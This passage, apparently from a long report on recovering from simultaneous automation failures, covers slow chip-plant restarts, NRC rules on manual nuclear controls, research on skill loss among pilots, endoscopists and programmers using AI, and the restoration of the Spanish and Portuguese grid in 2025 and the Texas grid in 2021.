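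NXP, a nearby chipmaker, says such plants restart slowly because even a split-second interruption to their utilities pauses the systems, and staff then have to recheck all the equipment and product. In February 2021 NXP lost all its utilities for an indefinite period, so it shut down both its Austin plants and evacuated everyone except the critical facilities team. It had never had to do this in more than 30 years in the area.

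Chip plants need fans, pumps and heaters to run continuously. Filtered air keeps dust off the wafers, and a tightly controlled temperature keeps the printing machines aligned. When these systems stop, particles can settle, chemicals can sit in pipes and machines can drift out of adjustment. Some partly finished wafers spoil because the next step has to follow within hours. After the power returns, engineers must clean the rooms, test each machine and run trial wafers before they can trust the product.

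Checking takes weeks because a tiny error matters when the process has hundreds of steps. If a chip passes through n steps and each succeeds with probability p, the share of good chips is

pⁿ.

If making a chip takes 500 steps and each step succeeds 99.99 percent of the time, about 95 percent of the chips work. If a hurried restart lowers that rate to 99.9 percent, only about 61 percent work. Hiring more people to run the machines can't make up for this, because many of the bad chips look identical to the good ones until somebody tests them.

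In ordinary times, the losses from such a stoppage are mainly financial. The Korea Times reported that the Austin shutdowns worsened an existing global chip shortage, but Samsung's other plants kept running. In a simultaneous failure, other sites would also need new chips to replace damaged controllers, so a repair crew could be waiting for a part from a factory that was weeks from restarting. The crew's best alternative would be to take chips from equipment that people could do without.

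### Manual controls in nuclear plants

Nuclear power plants are an exception to the trend towards removing manual controls. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires a plant that installs digital controls to consider what happens if all of them fail in the same way. The latest major revision of this policy, *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Veil, 2023), requires displays and controls in the main control room that are independent of the digital system and different enough from it that the same fault is unlikely to disable both. Operators must be able to use them to start critical safety functions and check whether those functions are working.

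Critical safety functions include stopping the nuclear chain reaction, cooling the reactor core and keeping radioactive material inside the containment building. The rule requires "system-level" controls, which let an operator start a whole safety system with one action. An operator who had to open each valve and start each pump separately might take too long or miss one.

The regulator is concerned about common-cause failure, the same weakness that Maersk had with its 150 connected domain controllers. If a plant's redundant safety channels run identical software, any undiscovered error in it is present in every channel, and unusual conditions can trigger it in all of them at once. NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides the agency's reviewers, adds that most digital systems are too complex to test fully.

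The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, raised this concern before plants had digital controls. In 1969 it asked reactor manufacturers to examine their designs for failures that could affect several safety systems at once. When plants began to adopt software, the NRC staff proposed that the separate manual controls be safety-grade, the standard for the most important equipment. The commissioners relaxed the proposal in 1993. They still required separate displays and controls, but these did not have to be safety-grade or hardwired (connected by dedicated wires instead of through software).

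A second computer with different software meets the rule if the plant can show that the same fault is unlikely to affect it. This protects well against an accidental bug, but it may protect less well against a simultaneous failure caused by an attacker who studies both systems, or by AI systems that can find faults in many kinds of software. A hardwired switch gives them much less to exploit. The policy allows but does not require plants to use such switches.

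The 2023 revision lets applicants use risk estimates to decide how much protection a possible failure deserves. Veil also allows an alternative to separate manual controls if the plant's design is just as safe. This could make sense for a reactor that cools itself without pumps or operators. But manual controls were a firm requirement, and a company can now argue for an exception. A regulator concerned with accidents at one plant may not consider how useful the controls would be if many plants lost their software together.

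Even the original rule did not require a manual backup for every function. The policy accepts manual action as a backup only if operators can take it in time, so a function that must start within seconds needs a different automatic system, much as the X-29 needed analogue computers. The required manual controls let operators shut the reactor down and cool it, but they do not guarantee that anyone could keep generating electricity without the normal control systems. After shutdown, the reactor still needs power for cooling, from the grid or its own generators, unless it is designed to cool without power. Manual controls therefore protect the plant and the people around it and preserve the equipment for a later restart, but the reactor supplies no electricity while it is shut down.

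Keeping people in control also has drawbacks. *NRC Moves to Boost Nuclear Plant Digital Upgrades*, from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, describes an example at the McGuire and Catawba plants in the Carolinas. Operators there used to adjust the water level in the steam generators by hand when the reactor ran at low power. The task was tricky, and mistakes sometimes shut the reactor down. A digital upgrade begun in 2006 now controls the level automatically. This equipment was outside the safety systems, so the rule on independent manual controls did not prevent the upgrade. The change probably made the plants more reliable, but operators now have fewer chances to practise an adjustment that they found difficult even when they made it regularly.

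## Experiments on how skills fade when machines do the work

A workforce can lose the ability to do a job by hand in three ways. The skill fades in people who once had it, newcomers never learn it, or the people who have it retire. Occasional practice can keep a pilot's skill from fading, but a trainee who has always relied on the machine must first learn to do the work without it. Experienced workers have to teach their successors before they retire. Since Bainbridge wrote, researchers have tested fading and learning on pilots, doctors and programmers, but they seem to have studied retirement much less.

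### What pilots forget

Some kinds of skill fade faster than others. In 1971 the psychologists Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but had become much worse at remembering procedures, doing mental arithmetic and picturing where the aircraft was. Watching an autopilot do most of the flying, as airline pilots do today, might preserve skills better than four months away.

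*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, although only two ever practised with all the automatic aids off. While descending towards the airport, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude about 10 percent of the time when flying by hand and 2 percent of the time on autopilot. The difference was not statistically significant.

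The 16 pilots did worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight management computer, which follows the planned route and shows the aircraft's position on a map. All had trained on beacons, but none still practised with them. Fifteen could still tune the equipment correctly, but the pilots had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Four failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

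The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument faults and introduced three faults. The pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but many did not work out what. When one altimeter lagged, five of the 16 pilots never checked another altimeter, and all five strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading failed, 15 pilots slowed down enough to trigger the warning of a stall, a loss of lift that can make an aircraft drop. Half of them triggered it at least four times.

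Casner and colleagues tested only sixteen volunteers. They had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group who had flown without automation, so they could not rule out that some had never been good at navigating by beacon. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors. The researchers take this as a sign that skills last longer in people who actively follow what the automation is doing, but easily distracted pilots might navigate badly anyway. The copilot in the simulator had also been told not to point out mistakes, and a real one would have caught some of them.

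Since 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions allow, and it addressed this again in 2022 guidance on managing an aircraft's flightpath. Flying by hand mainly exercises the skill that lasts longest, unless the pilot also turns off the navigation computer. Practising responses to faults may not help much either. Pilots who had sometimes practised them in airline training performed no better in the simulator, possibly because such training repeats a few familiar faults.

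### Polish doctors and an AI that finds growths

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021. The clinics then switched it on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

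The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. In the three months before they began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without AI.

The drop is large, but a comparison of two periods cannot settle the cause. What the researchers measured was

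change in detection = A + B,

where A is the effect of working with AI and B is the effect of everything else that changed between the two periods. They know that the sum is −6.0 percentage points, but not how it divides. Choosing AI days at random doesn't help, because the doctors had already been exposed to AI by then. A set of similar clinics that never introduced AI would have given an estimate of B.

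In January 2022 Poland suspended its screening programme, so the clinics had room for more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that busier and more tired doctors might have found fewer adenomas. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits.

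The patients' ages changed too little to account for the whole drop. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. Over the whole study, doctors found adenomas in 35.6 percent of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8 percent of younger patients. For age alone to lower detection by six percentage points, the share of patients aged 60 or over would have had to fall by about 29 points, yet the median age fell only from 62 to 59. Budzyń and colleagues also adjusted for age and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower after AI arrived.

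A heavier workload is harder to rule out as an explanation, because it would lower detection with or without the AI. On days when the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, also below the original 28.4 percent. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI may look better in randomised trials than it is, because the doctors in the comparison group have become worse, but a heavier workload would produce the same pattern. The clinics that started with the highest rates also had the largest falls, as one would expect if their earlier results had been partly luck.

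van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title, accept that the doctors' behaviour changed but object to calling it a loss. When a tool reliably does part of a job, doctors practise that part less and pay more attention to others. This becomes dangerous, they argue, when a hospital does not keep enough unaided skill for the days when the tool is missing or wrong, and they recommend scheduled practice with the AI off. The Polish researchers replied to this and other letters that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to provide a definitive answer.

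*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation closer to an AI outage. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before using AI, while using it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of patients in whom doctors found a growth. The Polish study counted adenomas and cancers, while the Norwegian one counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

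| Doctors | Before AI | AI on | AI off, between AI days | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | Not measured |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | Not measured | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | Not measured | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group was significantly worse after losing the AI than before using it. Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish effect may therefore be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI altogether, but the evidence is thin. The margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall in detection to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The AI had not improved their detection, so they may never have relied on it. The inexperienced doctors were still learning during the average of 17 months between the first and last phases, and their progress could have hidden a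 loss.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in clinicians in only one study, the Polish one.

### Newcomers who learn with AI help

Researchers can test whether AI keeps people from acquiring a skill by randomly assigning them to learn with or without it, which removes most of the doubt about cause. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, did this with 52 programmers in a study for the AI company Anthropic. The participants had to complete two short tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half could use an AI assistant, which would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

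The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points. (Anthropic gives the averages as 50 and 67 percent, a gap of 17 points.) The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which probably taught them how. More than half the participants had been programming for at least seven years, but those without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience.

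The AI group saved little time because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could have been chance. Four people who left all the coding to the AI were the fastest and averaged 39 percent on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 percent. Shen and Tamkin did not assign people to these ways of working, so the seven may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

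The experiment tested about an hour's learning on one library, with a quiz straight afterwards, so it is weak evidence of what a programmer would know after a year on the job. The assistant was also an older chat-based model, GPT-4o, and Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with newer AI agents that need fewer questions from the user. Their early trials suggest that it may become hard to find people who work without AI. In the first trial, 35 percent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a stricter warning. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

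Most later experiments had similar results. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that students with AI scored 89 percent on a coding task, while those without it scored 69 percent. On a quiz about what they had done, the AI users scored 41 percent and the others 53 percent. The gap was about the same 48 hours later, so the AI users had learned less at the start but did not forget faster. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a similar effect in a randomised reading experiment with 168 people. Participants who had used AI solved 76 percent of the final problems after losing it, while the others solved 89 percent. The AI users also skipped more problems, so some of the gap may have come from reduced patience rather than reduced ability.

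Not every experiment found that skills fade. *It's Complicated* (2026) cites a trial with 69 beginners aged 10 to 17. Those given an AI tool wrote better code while they had it, and without it they did not differ significantly from the others, either immediately or a week later. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), a randomised experiment, found that less educated participants did modestly better on follow-up questions if they had used AI. Those questions were about the task they had just finished, though, so participants may have remembered a good answer without being able to produce another.

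The design of the tool also seems to matter. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a trial in high-school mathematics in which unrestricted AI raised scores during practice but lowered them afterwards, while a version built to guide students largely avoided the harm. The paper also cautions that such trials do not by themselves establish a lasting loss of skill. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once help was removed. A company that wants its trainees to learn might therefore make AI slightly inconvenient to use.

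Longer records exist, but they are observational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use generally improved more slowly. This was not true of users connected to teams for elite competitions, where contestants must work without AI. Such contests may encourage people to use AI in ways that build skill, or they may select people who already do.

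An employer could easily miss the problem, because a firm's output can stay high while its junior staff learn very little. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that data on how people use AI at work are a much better measure of how they apply existing skills than of whether they are forming new ones.

### Retirement

Nobody can run an experiment on the retirement of a generation, but the arithmetic is simple. Suppose that workers stay in a trade for L years, that their ages are evenly spread, and that newcomers stop learning the manual method today. After t years, the share who ever learned it is

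1 − t/L.

If careers last 40 years, half the workforce will never have done a job by hand 20 years after it is automated. The most experienced people leave first, and many of the remaining workers who once did the job by hand will be out of practice.

Casner and colleagues warned that their reassuring result on hand skills assumes pilots mastered those skills at the start of their careers, as all 16 had. Airlines that cut this training would lose the benefit gradually, as older pilots left. Norsk Hydro's retired workers could reportedly still come back to help in 2019, but a company has that option only while its retirees are healthy and remember the work.

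### How quickly skills return

A faded skill is much less of a problem if people can recover it in an afternoon. Psychologists measure recovery as "savings", an idea from Hermann Ebbinghaus, who published experiments on his own memory in 1885. If a person first needed L hours to learn something and later needs R hours to relearn it, the savings are

(L − R) / L.

Ebbinghaus memorised lists of meaningless syllables, and when he relearned them a month later he saved only about a fifth of the original learning time. Physical skills come back much faster. In 1962 Edwin Fleishman and James Parker reported on people who had trained for weeks on a tracking task similar to a pilot's. After breaks of up to two years, these people had lost little of their skill, and they regained most of that loss within minutes of practice. Most manual operation of a plant falls between these cases, since it requires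 both handling the controls and remembering what to do next. Studies of how fast workers relearn a job after years of automation seem to be scarce, so any estimate for a whole industry is largely a guess.

Relearning adds to restart time. Suppose an operator's job takes 400 hours to learn, and an operator whose skills have lapsed can relearn it in 75 percent less time. Working ten hours a day, the lapsed operator is ready after ten days and a newcomer after forty. If a city has two weeks of stored supplies, only the lapsed operator will be ready before they run out. Lapsed operators may also have to practise on the real equipment, because a simulator needs working computers and electricity.

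Skilled people can also teach others. If k of them each train g learners in every round, and the learners then become teachers, the number of skilled people after j rounds is

k(1 + g)ʲ.

If ten operators each teach four people at a time, and everyone they train teaches four more in the next round, there will be 1,250 operators after three rounds. That takes a month if the learners are lapsed operators who need ten days each, and four months if they are newcomers. If everyone who knew the work has retired or died, people would have to work out the method from old manuals or by trial and error on machines they need to keep intact.

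## Restarting the Spanish and Portuguese grid in 2025

Operators who have to restart a national grid have usually never done it before. The Spanish government called the crisis of 28 April 2025 unprecedented in the country, so Spain's operators could know the procedure only from plans and exercises. Unlike Ukraine's crews in 2015, the Spanish and Portuguese operators had no live grid to reconnect customers to, and most power stations cannot start without electricity from the grid. Spain's operators still restored power to almost every customer by seven the next morning, and Portugal's rebuilt their smaller grid even sooner.

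The collapse took about 90 seconds. Power lines that carry little current push the voltage up, and power stations hold it down by absorbing reactive power. An expert panel of ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, identified Spain's shortage of this capacity that day as one of many interacting causes. According to the panel's slides, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), 355 megawatts of generation disconnected in Granada at 12:32:57, and another 1,655 megawatts followed within 20 seconds. Each loss raised the voltage further, which made more generators disconnect to protect themselves. Staff were manually switching the equipment that absorbs reactive power, and about 42 percent of its capacity was still unconnected at 12:32. Relays then cut off demand automatically, which helps when a grid is short of power but may have raised the voltage further in this case.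 By 12:33:30 Spain had lost 25,638 megawatts of demand and Portugal 5,900, the whole of both mainland grids, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Spanish investigators found no evidence of a cyberattack.

### How a black start works

A large power station needs electricity for its pumps, fans and controls before it can generate any. A black start therefore begins with the few plants that can start without the grid, and it runs roughly as follows:

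1. A plant starts on its own supply. Hydroelectric plants are well suited to this, because a battery or a small diesel generator can open the gates that let water into the turbine.
2. Operators connect the plant to a dead power line and bring a substation at the far end back to life.
3. They connect a small block of customers, wait for the frequency and voltage to settle, and then connect another block.
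4. The plant, lines and customers now form an island, a small grid that runs by itself. Its electricity starts larger power stations, which let it supply more customers.
5. Operators match the frequency and voltage of two islands and join them.

Any of these steps can shut the island down again. When operators connect customers, the generators slow down until their turbines produce more power, and the frequency falls. If nothing responds, it falls at a rate of

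f₀ΔP / (2HS)

hertz per second. Here f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the added demand and S is the capacity of the generators that are running. H is the number of seconds for which the energy in their spinning parts could supply their full output. Portugal's Castelo de Bode hydroelectric plant has a capacity of 159 megawatts. If H is 3 seconds, a typical sort of value, and the whole plant is running, connecting 10 megawatts of demand would make the frequency fall by about half a hertz per second. It would reach 48 hertz, the last point at which Spanish relays cut off demand, in under four seconds. The same 10 megawatts would take ten minutes to have that effect on a grid with 25,000 megawatts of generators. The turbine does respond, but water in a long pipe takes a few seconds to speed up, so operators have to keep the first blocks small.

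Operators also can't be sure how much power a block will draw when they reconnect it. After several hours without power, every refrigerator and water heater in a district switches on at once, so it may draw far more than it did before the blackout.

Voltage, by contrast, causes trouble when there is too little demand. A long line with few customers pushes the voltage up, and a single small plant may be unable to absorb enough reactive power to hold it down. Nearly every line is lightly loaded in the early hours of a restart. The same effect helped bring the grid down at 12:33. Switching on a large transformer also draws a brief surge of current, which can make a relay falsely detect a fault.

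Operators must join two islands when the islands' alternating currents are in step. If their frequencies differ by a tenth of a hertz, that happens only once every ten seconds, and closing the breaker at the wrong moment can send a surge through both islands and shut them down. A restart takes so many operations that some failures are likely even when everyone is competent. If it takes 100 switching operations and each has a 99 percent chance of going smoothly, the chance that all of them do is about 37 percent.

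### The timeline in both countries

Spain began with electricity from France and Morocco and supplemented it with black starts, according to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025). Portugal's only neighbour was Spain, so it had to begin with two black starts and received help from Spain later. Most of the times below come from the Spanish government's report and a timeline ENTSO-E (2025) published in May 2025. They are in Spanish time, an hour ahead of Portugal.

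| Time | Spain | Portugal |
|---|---|---|
| 12:33 | Grid collapses | Grid collapses |
| 12:35–12:43 | | Grid operator asks two plants to black start |
| 12:44 | First line from France live, to the Basque Country | |
| 13:04 | Line from Morocco live | |
| 13:07 | First customers reconnected, at Irún (31 megawatts) | |
| 13:35 | Line from France to Catalonia live | |
| About 14:34 | Southern island starts again after losing its Moroccan supply | |
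| 15:14 | First thermal power station connected | |
| 16:11 | | First plant black starts after failed attempts |
| 17:26 | | Second plant black starts after failed attempts |
| 17:49–19:53 | Main islands join one another | First line from Spain live at 18:36 |
| 22:30 | Nearly half of demand supplied | |
| 00:22 | | Transmission grid complete |
| About 04:00 | All transmission substations live | |
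| 07:00 | 99.95 percent of demand supplied | |

The French and Moroccan connections provided only a small part of the power Spain needed. In *Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula*, a preliminary analysis from a German university, Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues (2025) report that France supplied 700 megawatts within minutes and later up to 2,000, while Morocco supplied 900. Together they supplied at most about 11 percent of the demand Spain had lost. The connections were probably more valuable for stabilizing the grid. An island tied to the French grid shares the spinning mass of generators across Europe, so connecting a district of customers hardly changes the island's frequency.

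Three main islands grew from these connections, in Catalonia, the Basque Country and the south. Others formed around hydroelectric plants in Galicia, in Asturias and Cantabria, and along the Duero river. Power Peak Digest, an industry publication, reports that eight black-start islands were operating by 15:30 and that some lines disconnected repeatedly.

The restart then relied heavily on gas-fired power stations. Linnert and colleagues found that their output rose from about 5 gigawatts before the blackout to about 12 gigawatts during the restart. They took time to come back, with 13 thermal units connected to the grid by 21:20 and 31 by 03:09. The four nuclear reactors that had been running supplied no power for the restart. They had shut down safely and used emergency generators for cooling, and they were among the first places operators had to send electricity. All Spain's nuclear plants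 had an outside supply again by 14:46.

Portugal's grid operator, REN, called on the Castelo de Bode plant at 12:35 and the Tapada do Outeiro gas plant at 12:43, according to SEP, the Polish association of electrical engineers. Neither plant started at the first attempt, and Portugal had no working island until 16:11, more than three and a half hours after the collapse. Linnert and colleagues explain that Tapada do Outeiro, which has a capacity of 990 megawatts, does not sell electricity on the market and exists solely as a reserve. A cost-cutting owner would normally close such an idle plant, but Portugal used it to restore power to the north of the country.

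Digital Substation gives restoration times for the transmission grid of 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. Some Spanish customers waited longer because local distributors still had to reconnect them. The Spanish authorities did not consider supply fully restored until 14:36 on 29 April, 26 hours after the collapse.

### Plants that could not restart the grid

Spain's restoration plans divided the country into seven zones and relied on hydroelectric plants to start each one. Grid operators had drawn up the plans with the plants' owners, using information the owners provided. During the blackout, several plants that were legally required to start without outside power could not do so stably. They joined the restart only after electricity reached them from a section of the grid that was already running, usually one connected to France or Morocco. The Spanish government thinks this slowed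 the restart. The published version of its report leaves out the details, so outsiders can't tell how many plants failed or why.

A plant can fail at this task because its battery or diesel generator has gone unused for a year and may not work, or because its controls have settings that suit a large, stable grid but make a small island swing. It can also start successfully and then disconnect when it meets the high voltage of an empty line. In Texas, many of the designated restart plants were also out of action during the February 2021 freeze.

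According to Digital Substation's summary, the expert panel recommends testing black-start plants every three years and after any significant change to their voltage regulators or protection. Such tests would catch dead batteries, but they might miss a plant that starts well and then can't keep an island stable, unless they include energizing a dead line and supplying real customers. Those customers could lose power during the test, which gives grid operators a reason to keep it simple.

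### Telephones and mobile networks

Many people on the peninsula lost mobile service during the afternoon. Masts usually have batteries that last a few hours, and the restart took much longer in most places. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, saw traffic from Portugal fall by about half almost immediately and by about 90 percent within five hours, compared with the previous week. In Spain, it fell by about 60 percent at first and then by about 80 percent. The immediate drop was probably due mostly to home routers and office computers losing power. The later decline is consistent with masts, phones and laptops running out of charge, although traffic figures can't separate these causes.

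Spanish control centres also had difficulty reaching crews in the field, and in some cases the grid operator's control centre had difficulty reaching the distributors' control centres. Staff eventually solved these problems, but the Spanish government lists them among the reasons for delay. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that the final investigation also found communication problems affecting several distributors and large electricity users. A control room that cannot reach a substation has to send someone and then tell that person when to close the breaker. Restoring power can therefore depend on communications that themselves need power.

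### Live neighbours

France and Morocco could help because the collapse had not spread to them. Automatic protection disconnected the alternating-current lines to both countries at 12:33:21, before people could have decided to do it. A similarly fast response protected Majorca, which imports some of its electricity from the mainland through a direct-current cable. When the cable stopped at 12:33:23, the frequency in the Balearic Islands dropped to about 49 hertz, but local power stations made up the difference and no customers lost supply.

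Spain re-energized a line 11 minutes after the collapse and reconnected its first customers after 34 minutes, while Portugal took 3 hours and 38 minutes to get a single plant running. The comparison is rough because Portugal relied on only two plants and both had trouble. If France and Morocco had also lost power, Spain would have been in Portugal's position, with more than four times the demand and several hydroelectric plants that could not keep an isolated section of the grid stable.

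Portugal's experience is the better guide to a simultaneous failure, in which no country has a neighbour with a working grid. Two plants started and formed islands without outside help, which is encouraging. But the first line from Spain was energised only 70 minutes after the second plant succeeded, so there is little indication of how long the plants would have taken to supply the whole country by themselves.

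A longer restart would have brought new problems. Each failed attempt uses some of the plant's battery charge or diesel. Substations also have batteries to power the relays and move the breakers when the grid is dead, but these generally last for hours rather than days. Once they are empty, crews have to bring generators to each substation before they can reconnect it. Restart time therefore depends partly on how long the batteries and fuel last, and early delays can cause further ones.

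### Undamaged equipment and spare transformers

The grid could recover overnight because its heavy equipment still worked. Digital Substation reports that at least ten generator disconnections violated the applicable requirements, and that protection meant to safeguard individual plants helped spread the collapse. But disconnecting a generator exposed to excessive voltage also preserves it for the restart. This protection is automated, so if a software fault had frozen the relays or an attacker had changed their settings, the voltage might have damaged transformers that operators needed a few hours later.

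At 21:39 operators tried to connect one of the lines between Galicia and Portugal, but a small breaker fault at the Spanish end kept it out of use until 02:37. By then Portugal had other connections, so the delay had little effect.

A destroyed transformer would be much more serious. Large transformers change the voltage between power stations, long-distance lines and local networks. They can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and most are built to order. In February 2025, the International Energy Agency reported in *Building the Future Transmission Grid* that buyers wait up to four years for a large power transformer and that average waiting times had almost doubled since 2021. The Ukrainian estimate of more than a year for new grid equipment is optimistic by comparison, perhaps because Ukraine gets priority.

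Spare transformers shorten the wait only if they are suitable, because a transformer built for one substation may have the wrong voltage or connections for another. Grid operators seldom publish how many spares they hold. Under a scheme begun in 2006, participating American utilities must keep a certain number of spare transformers. They must sell them to a member that needs them, but only after a terrorist attack destroys a substation and the president declares an emergency. An accidental automation failure would not trigger this obligation, although utilities could still help one another voluntarily.

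A country that lost a few transformers would still have electricity during a four-year wait for replacements. Transmission grids have several routes between most places, and operators could ration electricity, run some lines below capacity and move transformers from less important sites. If no other country had lost transformers, it might also persuade other buyers to give up their places in the factory's queue. If many countries lost transformers at the same time, they would compete for the same places, and the factories might lack the electricity to build replacements.

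### Control rooms and trained staff

Spain's operators could see most of their network and control much of it remotely throughout the restart. The work slowed where remote control failed. Several distributors could not operate some of their substations from their control centres, even after electricity had returned and they had permission to connect customers, so they sent crews to operate them on site, as the Ukrainian companies had done. Rural areas took longer because they have more substations, farther apart, for the same demand.

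Operators managed without other automation for most of the restart. A central system normally adjusts Spain's power stations every few seconds to keep supply equal to demand. Operators restarted it at 00:06, when nearly half of demand had returned, and only one participant was connected at first. Until then, operators presumably balanced the islands by telling plants what to produce, while each turbine's own governor handled the fastest changes. The electricity market, which normally decides which plants run, was also suspended, and trading resumed only for the following day. Operators also limited the output of wind, solar and some smaller plants until 07:03.

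Without working control rooms, staff at a hydroelectric plant could still hold a small island steady by watching a frequency meter and adjusting the flow of water. But they couldn't see which lines beyond the first substation were live, or tell when another island was ready to join. People would have to pass this information by telephone or radio, so a country might be left with dozens of small islands for days. Spain kept most of its controls when its grid failed, and Ukraine's distributors still had a live grid when they lost their controls in 2015. Neither case shows that operators could cope with losing both, as they might in a broad automation failure.

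Rehearsal matters because a restart leaves little time to work out who should do what. SEP credits the help from France and Morocco to years of cooperation between their control centres and Spain's. French operators had a line to Spain live within 11 minutes. They could hardly have done so if they had first needed to negotiate how much power to send and who would switch which breaker. With the same lines and power stations but without that preparation, operators would have connected customers more cautiously or made more mistakes, and each mistake could have collapsed an island.

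According to heise online, staff could not switch the voltage-control equipment fast enough to stop the collapse, and the expert panel wants automatic systems to replace such manual interventions. This is sensible when a cascade lasts 90 seconds. But as Bainbridge would have predicted, automation would also give operators less practice at handling voltage, one of the hardest parts of a restart.

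## Electricity, gas and communications that need one another to restart

Gas-fired power stations did much to restore Spain's grid in April 2025, but only because they still had gas to burn. In February 2021, Texas ran short of electricity and gas at the same time during a cold spell, and came close to having to restart its grid without enough gas. Many Texan power stations burn gas, and the wells and processing plants that supply it run on electricity. This is a circular dependency, a loop in which each system needs another to be running before it can start.

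### The night Texas nearly lost its grid

The main account is FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint investigation by the US energy regulator and the organisation that sets reliability standards for North American grids. Gas wells began to freeze around 7 February. Icy roads also kept trucks from collecting the water that comes up with the gas, and a well shuts down automatically when its water tanks are full. At power stations across Texas and the neighbouring states, freezing accounted for 44 percent of generator failures and gas supply problems for 27 percent.

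Soon after midnight on 15 February, ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, was losing generators faster than it could replace them. At 1:20 am it began ordering local utilities to cut off customers. The frequency, normally 60 hertz, kept falling and dropped below 59.4 hertz at 1:51. Below that level, relays that protect the generators can start a nine-minute timer. If the timer had run out, the relays would have disconnected about 17,000 megawatts of generation, more than a quarter of the supply. The frequency rose back above 59.4 hertz after 4 minutes and 23 seconds, by which time ERCOT had ordered cuts of 8,500 megawatts. Operators had time to save the grid by ordering these cuts because the decline was much slower than in Spain.

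It is less certain that the whole grid would have gone down. FERC and NERC say only that losing the 17,000 megawatts could have caused a total blackout. Other relays cut off customers automatically at 59.3 hertz, and the lowest frequency that night was 59.304. A slightly deeper fall would have triggered many of them, which might have prevented a total blackout or made the frequency overshoot and disconnected more generators. The greatest danger was that the frequency would settle between the two settings, too high to trigger most of the automatic cuts but low enough to keep the timer running.

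### How the cuts reduced the gas supply

By the evening of 15 February, the cuts had reached 20,000 megawatts. Utilities keep lists of critical customers, such as hospitals, whose circuits they try to leave on, but most of the gas facilities the investigators surveyed were not listed. ERCOT did not foresee that its orders would reduce the fuel supply to its own power stations, partly because local utilities choose which circuits to switch off.

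Cold weather reduced the gas supply more than the deliberate power cuts did. Freezing and other effects of the weather caused 58 percent of the fall in gas production across the region, and loss of electricity caused 23.5 percent. The second figure includes losses from storm damage to power lines, which the investigators could not separate from the deliberate cuts. The timing also suggests that the cuts did not cause the whole shortage, because 60 percent of the gas-fired generating units that had trouble getting fuel were already having trouble by 14 February, before ERCOT cut off anyone's power.

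The loop between electricity and gas still made the gas shortage worse. On 17 February, the worst day, gas production in Texas was 70 percent below its January average, and loss of electricity caused about 22 percent of the regional fall. If the same share applied in Texas, production with a perfect electricity supply would have fallen by about 55 percent. This would have left 45 percent of normal output instead of 30 percent, or about 50 percent more gas.

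Road conditions kept crews from driving to some wells, so a fallback that relied on visiting every well would have failed. One gas producer used remote control to restart wells that had shut down for reasons other than freezing, and to turn off the wells that produced the most water so that its tanks filled more slowly. FERC and NERC recommend such controls to other producers, with spare batteries to keep them running.

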